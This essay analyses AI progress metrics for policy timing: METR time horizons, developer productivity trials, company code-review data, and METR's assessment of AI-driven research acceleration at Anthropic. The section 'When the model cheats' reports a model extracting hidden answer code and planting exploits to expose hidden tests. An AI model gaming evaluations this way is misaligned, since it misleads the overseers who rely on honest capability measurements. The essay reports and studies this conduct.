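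A few tasks can move a result this close to the limit. About 15% of the suite is public, including all five RE-Bench problems. When METR's researcher removed the public tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 12 hours to just over seven. Nearly all the drop came from the RE-Bench problems. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of them, which involves training a chatbot, while Opus 4.5 never had. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The researcher considers the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 also does well on other optimisation problems of this type.

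The human times are also uncertain. METR timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and estimated the rest. A METR researcher found that 80% of individual human times fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of the estimates within a factor of four. These errors tend to inflate the best models' horizons, because the tasks with the longest recorded times include many that people happened to do slowly or that a researcher overestimated. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but the researcher could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

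Most of these adjustments lower the recent 50% horizons, and nearly all the adjusted values stay within METR's very wide intervals. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is therefore more likely too high than too low, at least for this set of tasks.

### When the model cheats

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 ran into a different problem, cheating, which METR (2026) defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its standard harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. METR thinks the wording of the harness's instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

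The horizon depends heavily on how METR detects and treats attempts that involve cheating. Suppose that in every eight attempts at 16-hour tasks, a model succeeds without cheating in two, passes by cheating in three and fails in three. If METR counts cheating as failure, the success rate is 25%. If it discards those attempts, the rate is two out of five, or 40%, and if it accepts them, 62.5%. If the success curve had the same slope as Claude Opus 4.5's and no other tasks affected the fit, the 50% horizon would be about two and a half, eight or 38 hours, respectively.

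Each of the three treatments has a problem. Counting the attempts as failures assumes that the model could never have solved those tasks honestly. Accepting them credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them can overstate the model's horizon, because if it cheats mainly when it is stuck, many of its likely failures are dropped. I would treat the horizon calculated by counting the attempts as failures as a lower bound, since including any honest successes it misses could only raise the figure.

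### The suite of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 METR published a new round of results. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents them as evidence on whether AI could speed up AI research. The new suite adds more open-ended work and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises coverage by MIT Technology Review. The length of the tasks AI can complete still appears to be growing exponentially when software can check the work. This makes it less likely that the rise of early 2026 came only from a shortage of hard tasks.

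The same summary gives the earlier chart's doubling time as four months. That is closest to version 1.1's doubling time of 131 days since 2023, and noticeably longer than its 89 days since 2024.

Longer tasks allow the suite to measure longer time horizons but make human completion times harder to establish. Timing three people on a 40-hour task takes three working weeks in total, and some of them may not finish. The longest horizons measured with the new suite therefore probably depend on estimated human times at least as much as those in version 1.1 did.

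Models did worse on tasks that call for judgment. METR asked them to design new tests for AI systems, and its researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. According to the same article, however, METR rates Claude Opus 5.5 and its contemporaries "borderline above the bar" on this work, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

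Moving from clearly below the bar to borderline above it in a year is real progress, but nobody can calculate a doubling time from two verbal grades. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish. The gap is unsurprising, because reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* likewise found that its evidence of acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics.

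METR had already begun to rely on other tests for the strongest models. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, METR (2026) spent ten business days testing the model on five tasks to judge whether it would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research. One task was to rate conceptual arguments. Another was a restricted version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible.

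METR also uses the speedrun to measure an "expenditure horizon", the budget in dollars at which an AI agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that people needed roughly 16 hours of work, or about $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. METR let six models spend up to $10,000 per run, and their expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise.

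This measure avoids the pass-or-fail scoring that causes problems for the longest time horizons on the chart. But it covers only one contest, and the human cost comes from an AI model's estimates and interviews with two contributors. At METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour, $3,300 pays for about 22 hours of human work.

### Whether the tasks resemble real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers, because its tasks are so artificial. He draws on METR's own list of ways the tasks differ from real work: software scores every task, no task involves cooperating or competing with other agents, few require using a limited resource sparingly, and few penalize mistakes.

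METR accepts most of this. It warns on its results page that an eight-hour horizon does not mean a model can do eight hours of an experienced employee's work. The tasks are closer to what a new hire or outside contractor who doesn't know the project or the people could do in that time. METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when software scored it. For example, maintainers rejected about half of the SWE-bench fixes that had passed automated scoring.

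Newer models have not closed this gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

The right timing for rules depends heavily on whether the gap between test and workplace performance stays the same or grows. If real work always cut a model's horizon to a tenth, models would reach any given length of real task 3.3 doublings later than the chart indicates, or about 14 months at the 131-day rate, but the doubling time would not change. METR's follow-up work in other fields is consistent with a constant gap, since it found similar exponential trends at very different levels. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, based on OpenAI's and Google's internal figures, that the gap is widening. If he is right, the chart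 overstates the speed of progress as well as the level, and projections from it become less accurate every year.

Witkin also complains that METR timed a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR describes its testers as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It concedes that its times are probably too long, because the testers know less about each task than someone who does similar work every day. As with artificial tasks, a bias that lengthens all human times by the same proportion would raise every horizon without changing the doubling time. A bias that grows with the length of the task would make progress look faster than it is. Version 1.1 has measured human times for only five of its longest tasks, so nobody can rule this out.

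### Why 50%, and what a second attempt is worth

A 50% horizon can seem to inflate the numbers, since few employers would keep a programmer who failed half the time. Witkin notes that the 80% horizons are much shorter. METR replies that the trends at 50% and 80% are very similar, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. This is a good defence of the doubling time but a weaker one of the headline hours, which readers can easily mistake for the length of job they could safely give an AI.

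The success rate that matters for policy depends on what happens after a failure. An attacker who can try a hundred times needs to succeed only once, while a hospital that installs a faulty update may not get a second chance. Rules on cyberattacks and rules on safety-critical software would therefore need to be based on different points on the same curve.

Retries also help less than one would expect from the 50% figure. In METR's data, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would raise its success rate to roughly two-thirds, because it would keep failing the tasks it had always failed. If it had an even chance on every task, five attempts would solve about 97% of them.

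The GPT-5 results also show that the time a task takes a person is an uneven guide to how hard it is for an AI. Of two tasks that each take a person two hours, the model may do one easily and be unable to do the other. This is consistent with METR's finding that human time strongly predicts success across the whole suite, because a clear average trend over many tasks can still be a poor guide to any particular one. The mix of tasks therefore affects the results, as the large effect of five RE-Bench problems on Opus 4.6's result showed.

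### Whether twice the hours means twice the ability

A more basic objection concerns the chart's vertical axis. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that claims about how fast AI improves need an interval scale, on which each unit represents the same amount of improvement, just as each degree Celsius represents the same change in temperature. According to the essay, no measure of AI capability has such a scale.

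Hours are a physical unit, but here they measure the person's time, not the model's ability. Suppose that a model has a fixed chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. If it gets through an hour safely 90% of the time, its 50% horizon is 6.6 hours. At 95% the horizon is 13.5 hours, and at 99% it is 69 hours. The improvement from 95% to 99% can accurately be described as either a gain of four percentage points in hourly reliability or a fivefold increase in the horizon.

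METR tested straight-line and hyperbolic curves on the models released up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. This shows how the length of tasks that models can complete, measured by how long they take humans, has grown from model to model, but the underlying ability could follow a different curve.

The objection matters less for some uses of the chart than for others. A rule that takes effect when a model can complete a certain kind of task needs only a reliable test of that ability, so the shape of the trend is irrelevant. Measuring tasks in hours also works for forecasting whether models will handle week-long software tasks before a law takes effect, provided the human completion times are sound. But the chart does not support the claim that AI as a whole is becoming twice as capable every four months.

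## Trials and field studies of programmers who use AI

Benchmarks and time horizons measure what an AI system can do on its own. Rules on jobs or software quality depend more on uplift, which is how much faster or more productive AI makes people. Early experiments reported large gains but used artificial tasks. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) cites one that found a 56% speed-up in building a very basic web server. Models have probably seen many similar programs during training.

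### METR's 2025 trial

Becker and colleagues at METR tested AI on real work. They recruited 16 programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects and paid them $150 an hour. Each programmer listed bugs to fix and features to add in their own project, and predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. If the programmers had chosen for themselves, they might have saved AI for the tasks it suits, which would have made it look more useful than it is.

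The programmers completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without it, and the average task took two hours. When they could use AI, they mostly chose Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent. They ran it with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

Tasks took 19% longer when programmers could use AI, and METR (2026) gives a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. The programmers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts had predicted cuts of 39% and 38%. The programmers predicted which tasks would take longer reasonably well (a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times), but they were wrong about the effect of AI. Programmers who are surveyed about whether AI makes them faster could therefore be wrong even about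 the direction of the effect.

Screen recordings and interviews suggest some reasons why AI slowed the programmers down. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. They had worked on their projects for five years on average and knew unwritten conventions that the AI did not follow. AI slowed them down more on the tasks they knew best.

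The programmers also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of predicted work when they were allowed to use AI. Measuring output in lines would therefore have shown a gain, even though the trial found that the work took longer when AI was allowed.

Becker and colleagues warn against generalising from this result. The average project in the trial was ten years old and had over a million lines of code, and the researchers think AI may well speed up work on small, new projects. The models used in the trial are also long out of date.

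### Why METR could not repeat the trial

In August 2025 METR began a second trial with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks now took the original programmers 18% less time (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result on its own shows that AI helped.

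METR nevertheless thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, and by more than these figures suggest, because many no longer wanted to work without it. Some declined to take part, and in surveys 30% to 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 without it.

A trial can miss most of AI's effect if programmers withhold a few tasks from it. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that would each take 20 hours by hand. AI cuts two of them to two hours each and the other eight to 19 hours each. All ten tasks then take 156 hours instead of 200, a saving of 22%. If the programmer withholds the two tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial measures a saving of 5%.

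A reanalysis of the data, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), is consistent with this kind of bias. It estimates a speed-up of 6% across the whole sample and 12% on tasks that programmers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The withheld tasks were presumably like the latter, but nobody can calculate the time saved on them because they are missing from the data.

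METR had also cut the pay for this trial to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part. Some programmers ran several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, so they struggled to report how long a single task had taken. One programmer finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. The change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% saving is therefore a poor measure of how much the tools improved, especially because six of the original 16 programmers did not return.

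METR is considering shorter, better-paid trials and trials in which the researchers choose the tasks. It could also assign each person to use AI on all tasks or on none. This would give programmers less reason to withhold particular tasks, but it would make those who depend on AI even harder to recruit.

### A company that set out to double its output

Records of ordinary work avoid the recruitment problem because they cover people who would not join a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized company that sells software to businesses. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double productivity, measured in merged pull requests per engineer, within a year. The company paid for Cursor and later Claude Code without limiting how much anyone could use them. It gave the researchers data on 802 developers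 and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026, but took no part in the analysis.

The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. That increase includes the effects of everything else that changed at the company, including pressure from the target. To isolate the effect of AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using it, then subtracted the change over the same months among developers whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46 at the level of use reached in April 2026. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the rest of the gain came as they used it more.

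The estimated size of the effect depends on the method. When the researchers treated adoption as a single step, their simplest calculation gave a 42% gain in output. Two stricter methods gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. The researchers think the stricter methods understate the effect, because they count the company-wide surge of early 2026 as an effect of the time period rather than of AI. But developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and a productive developer may use more AI because they have more work under way. The researchers are more confident that AI raised output than about how much it did.

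The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain in pull requests. This is good evidence that developers did not simply game the pull request target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. It does not show that the extra code was worth having, since developers in METR's trial also produced more lines without saving time.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories (stores of project code) created since 2022, but by only 12% in older ones, a gain statistically indistinguishable from zero. That fits METR's finding on old, complex projects, although the newer repositories also use more modern technology. He and colleagues consider their results an upper bound for the industry because conditions at this company were so favourable.

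### Who checks the extra code

The number of pull requests at the company rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer faced about twice as many. The company coped mainly by handing review to AI. According to He and colleagues, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human review also became less detailed, as the share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

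*On Autopilot?* (2026) reports that most open-source pull requests made by people working with AI are closed without explicit review.

At the company, less human review did not lead to an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes, and after merging an AI-written change they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. However, these measures can miss hidden defects, service failures and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they do not rule out some harm.

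### More code, slightly more software, no more users

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied whether extra code becomes finished software that people use. They combined public GitHub records for over 100,000 developers with Microsoft's internal data on use of GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year might have been using AI privately.

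The table gives their estimates for 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of related changes, and a release is a packaged version of the software with its own number.

| Measure of output | Autocomplete | Agents that a developer supervises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
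| Releases | +10% | +20% |

The study's headline figure is a 180% rise in commits, compared with 30% in releases. The 180% is the sum of the two effects on commits in the table and another 34% from agents that work unattended. Demirer and colleagues measured the effect of autocomplete on people who adopted it in 2022 and the effect of agents on people who adopted them in 2025, so the total does not describe any one group of developers.

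The headline figure is also an average of individual percentages, so a hobbyist who goes from one commit a week to two counts as much as a professional who goes from 100 to 200. Supervised agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers but by 62% among the most active quarter, so the total amount of code must have grown by less than the headline figure.

People often adopt a new tool at the start of a busy period, which could exaggerate its effect. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by running the same analysis on Docker, a tool for packaging software that does not use AI. Docker adopters made 23% more commits in the long run, compared with 109% more for adopters of supervised agents. The timing of adoption is therefore unlikely to explain most of the increase in commits with agents.

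The evidence on releases is weaker because it covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, which excludes most of the sample. Releases rose by 29% among developers who adopted Claude Code but hardly at all among those who adopted OpenAI's Codex or GitHub's supervised agent. The researchers cannot tell whether such differences come from the tools or from the people who chose them.

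Demirer and colleagues also looked at app stores. Developers published between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that new apps received in their first three months did not rise, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also roughly flat. The new apps may be poor, or people may not be finding them, and the researchers cannot tell which.

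App stores and public code do not show software that companies build for their own use. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, cite a McKinsey survey in which 32% of respondents said their organisation had forgone at least one software purchase because it could build what it needed with coding agents. The survey does not show how much the forgone purchases would have cost or whether the replacements worked. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat flat app downloads as proof that the extra code is useless.

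The effect across all programmers was far smaller when agents were just starting to spread. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the US and had raised the quarterly output of online code by 3.6%.

### What ten times faster coding does to a project

Writing code is only part of making software. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code, test the product and get people to adopt it. If those steps take as long as before, they limit the gain from faster coding, a relationship that computer engineers call Amdahl's law. If coding makes up a share *s* of a project and becomes *k* times faster, the project as a whole speeds up by a factor of

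1 / ((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

Suppose a project takes 100 days, 40 of them spent coding. If AI makes coding ten times faster, those 40 days become four. The other 60 days do not change, so the project takes 64 days and is about 1.6 times faster. If coding then becomes another ten times faster, the project takes 60.4 days, which saves only another 3.6 days.

The other steps can also get slower. If 15 of the 60 days are spent on review and the extra code doubles that time, the project takes 79 days and is only 1.3 times faster. If AI instead halves the time for everything except coding, the project takes 34 days and is almost three times faster.

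Demirer and colleagues fitted a more general model of this kind to their data on autocomplete. Each step in the model combines the previous step's output with human work, and neither substitutes well for the other. Their fitted values imply that if human work stayed fixed, even unlimited output at one step would raise output at the next by at most about 59%. They call the model highly stylised, but it explains how a very large increase in lines of code can produce so few extra releases.

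These limits may not last, since agents, unlike autocomplete, can prepare whole pull requests. Demirer and colleagues think the gap between code and finished software may narrow as AI takes over later steps. Output of finished software could therefore rise slowly while coding ability improves greatly, then jump once AI can review or test code well. A forecast extrapolated from the slow period would not predict that jump.

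The same reasoning applies to claims by AI companies. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, notes that eight times as much merged code at Anthropic does not mean eight times as much research. He still estimates that, if the code is as good as before, coding agents more than doubled researchers' output.

### Jobs for programmers

A company whose programmers become more productive can employ fewer of them or build more software. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer recommends smaller teams. Companies could then retrain or hire people for the later steps, or keep all their developers and run more teams. These choices affect employment very differently, and productivity data cannot show which one companies will make.

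There is little direct evidence on programmers' jobs. Malo and colleagues cite job advertisement data that show a weaker market for junior software roles, and a study that found weaker demand for freelance work that is easy to automate than for work that needs manual skills. But they point out that advertisements reflect general hiring conditions as well as AI. A company short of money for reasons unrelated to AI might stop hiring juniors first, because it can do so without dismissing anyone.

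Studies of productivity disagree on who benefits most. Daniotti and colleagues found that the gains went mostly to experienced developers, according to He and colleagues. At the company that set the doubling target, AI raised output by 27% among developers in the lowest tier and 42% among senior ones, but this difference could be due to chance. Managers gained the most, at 86%, probably because many had written little code before. None of this shows that AI caused the weak job market for junior developers. A better test would compare junior hiring at companies that adopted AI heavily with junior hiring at similar companies that did not.

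### Timing rules on jobs and software quality

The time horizon is a poor guide to when programmers' jobs will change. The company that set out to double its output took ten months to do it, even with a direct instruction from management and unlimited access to tools. At a doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon would have grown about fivefold over those ten months. He et al. report that the company's spending on Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Companies with older code or smaller budgets will probably take longer to double their output.

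A government deciding when to expand retraining or unemployment support should therefore watch hiring and wages more closely than benchmark scores. But the current studies may understate how fast the change is now, because none measured developers' output after April 2026.

There is a stronger case for introducing rules on software quality early. At the company studied by He and colleagues, AI review overtook human review within months of the announcement, well before output had doubled. Nobody has shown that this caused harm, so a law requiring a person to review every change would be hard to justify. It would be cheaper to require hospitals, banks and their suppliers to record which changes no person had reviewed and which failures followed, and these records would provide the missing evidence on harm.

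Such records are more useful if they start while some people still work without AI. METR's second trial had problems because too few programmers were willing to work without it, and Demirer and colleagues had to go back a year to find a comparison group. A government that wants to know in 2028 how AI affected jobs or software faults will need data from before AI use became almost universal.

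## Progress measured inside Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Outsiders can study released models and public code, but AI companies work with newer models before anyone else. If AI is speeding up AI research, the effect should appear first inside those companies. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR examine its internal data, and OpenAI and Google published records of how often their agents complete real research tasks. The Anthropic data suggest that progress has become about twice as fast. In the OpenAI and Google records, agents failed at real work far more often than benchmark trends would predict.

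### How a capabilities index combines many benchmarks

A capabilities index gives each model a single score, estimated from its results on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the distance between the model's capability, *C*, and the benchmark's difficulty, *D*:

expected score = σ(*a*(*C* − *D*))

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time-horizon curve, and *a* sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise as models improve. Software finds the values of *C*, *D* and *a* that best fit all the known scores at once.

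Suppose *a* is 1 for two benchmarks, and model A scores 88% on the first and 27% on the second. By the formula, A's capability is two units above the first benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the second's, so the second benchmark is three units harder. Model B takes only the second and scores 73%, which puts it one unit above that benchmark's difficulty and two units above A. The formula predicts that B would score 98% on the first benchmark. The same two-unit lead would therefore be 10 percentage points on the first benchmark and is 46 on the second. An index that measures capability in these units can follow progress after individual benchmarks become saturated.

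A point on the index is an arbitrary unit, like a degree of temperature. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, gives Epoch's estimate that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a gain of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam notes in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that a gain of about five points has corresponded to a doubling of METR's 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, close to the 131-day doubling time METR found for models since 2023.

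Growth in the ECI has sped up before. Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of progress, including the ECI, and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four measures, the ECI among them, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. A single new technique can therefore speed up progress without automated AI researchers.

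Anthropic calculates its own version, called AECI, which includes models it has not released.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff investigated how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. METR staff held around 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) and headcount, staff surveys, and records of code and spending on AI agents. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that they did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the analysis.

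METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that AECI scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it previously made in two.

The interval understates the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa points out, it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR varied its other choices, such as the assumed spread of task difficulty, it got results from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Equal steps on the index also may not represent equal improvements, as with the hours on METR's time-horizon chart. If an index rises from 100 to 110 in one year and to 130 in the next, the pace of progress has doubled only if a point near 130 represents as much improvement as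 a point near 100.

METR's overall judgement draws on more than the index. Most of the staff on the project believe that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. That range is informal, unlike the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

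The result went against expectations. METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because research tends to yield diminishing returns and progress depends heavily on growth in computing power. Its finding is therefore unlikely to be simply a product of confirmation bias. The newsletter writer Zvi recalls that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

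The difference between these figures may sound modest, but it matters a lot for lawmakers. Suppose a rule takes 18 months to take effect, five points still correspond to one doubling, and the pace stays constant. At 14 points a year, the 80% horizon grows about 18-fold by then. At 1.4 times that pace it grows about 59-fold, and at 1.9 times about 250-fold. Governments should not plan around the last figure, because it assumes that an estimate for one company holds everywhere for the full 18 months.

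### What Anthropic removed from the report

METR wrote about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. METR says the company redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR was allowed to publish its main conclusions and say where they relied on redacted evidence. It acknowledges that readers must rely on its judgement much more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

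Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defends the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He also says many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promises a report with Anthropic's analysis.

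His argument is a reason not to publish the details, but a weaker reason to keep them from a government body that could check METR's conclusions in confidence. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public during the investigation, and both rapid progress and tight control of trade secrets could help the sale. This concern about financial incentives applies less to METR, which NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports is funded by donations and does not accept payment for its evaluations.

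### A jump, a catch-up or a bigger budget

The acceleration may have been a single jump. Anthropic fitted a line to the AECI scores of eight of its leading models up to Claude Opus 4.6, and the line rises about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, scored 5.8 points above the line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only one point above the line.

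In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, Todd suggested at the time that Mythos might be a fluke, or that Anthropic might have raised training compute by an unusually large amount. The model cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggests it was about five times larger. A company can't repeat such an increase every few months.

A one-time jump and a lasting change in pace look alike at first. If an index normally rises one point a month, but one model adds six extra points halfway through the first year, the index grows 18 points that year instead of 12, or 1.5 times as much. By the end of the second year, it has grown 30 points instead of 24, only 1.25 times as much. If the pace had doubled from the start, the ratio would stay at two.

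Later models are therefore the best test, and METR had three that were not public. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that they finished training in July, in August to September and in September to October. Zvi thinks it is defensible to read the public models as showing a single jump at Mythos, but not once these three are included. Anthropic's earlier estimate, in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5, was an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's was 1.9, which Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes to the addition of the newer models. Three models over a few months are decent evidence against a one-off jump, but outsiders cannot check their scores.

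Catching up with rivals is harder to rule out. Todd notes that Anthropic had been behind on the ECI, and Naam believes much of its acceleration came from closing that gap. A company that is behind can improve quickly by adopting methods that have already worked elsewhere. METR lists an unusually slow period before late 2025 as a reason its estimate could be too high. Bot Mutiny reports that the acceleration fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR suggests the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

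OpenAI's 16.4 points a year also fits the catch-up explanation, as it is only about a sixth above Epoch's 14. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different versions of the index and cover different periods. Still, if AI tools alone had doubled the pace at Anthropic, I would expect a larger effect at OpenAI, whose researchers use similar tools just as heavily. I would give the 1.4 more weight than the 1.9 as a guide to the industry.

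According to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to account for much of the acceleration, though they leave open how much of the gain came from AI. This seems to conflict with METR, which is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. But companies also spend money on staff, data, experiments and running AI agents. Brinsa reports that one Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the largest factor. If a company spends more on agents that then speed up its research, both spending and AI contribute to the acceleration.

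### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR thinks causes other than AI played a large role when the pace first picked up in late 2025. It guesses that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. This estimate is subjective, the main evidence for it is redacted, and Anthropic's staff disagree about the share.

Taken literally, the two estimates can be combined. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, or about 0.7. AI by itself would then have raised the pace to about 1.7, so progress could be about twice as fast without AI alone having doubled it.

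Anthropic's statements over the preceding months were slightly more cautious than METR's. In August, Brinsa reports, the company claimed in a public document that AI had produced a substantial speed-up, but less than twofold. A private version of the document gave a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that document. In September, according to Zvi, the technical document for Claude Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more.

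"Not yet two" and "about two" are compatible estimates when the uncertainty runs from 1.3 to 3. The difference matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to a doubling caused by AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

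### Why twice the progress takes more than twice the research

Drawing on METR's estimate, Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made each researcher several times more productive. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the redacted material.

Models improve because companies train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. AI tools mainly speed up the search for better methods. If better methods used to supply half of all progress, and growth in training compute stays the same, researchers must find them three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress (0.5 + 0.5 × 3 = 2). If methods used to supply two-thirds, the required speed-up is 2.5 times. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and its causes, Cotra uses a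 range of two to three.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work, *L*, and computing power for experiments, *E*. Cotra uses a simple economic model in which the two matter equally:

research output ∝ √(*L* × *E*)

If *E* grows no faster than before, doubling research output takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates an uplift of about ten times for today's researchers, but stresses that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

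The required increase in researchers' work depends heavily on the square root, which assumes that work and experiments count equally. Before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find, the increase would be only about three to five times if work counted twice as much as experiments, and eight to 27 times if experiments counted twice as much. Nobody has measured which weighting is right for an AI company.

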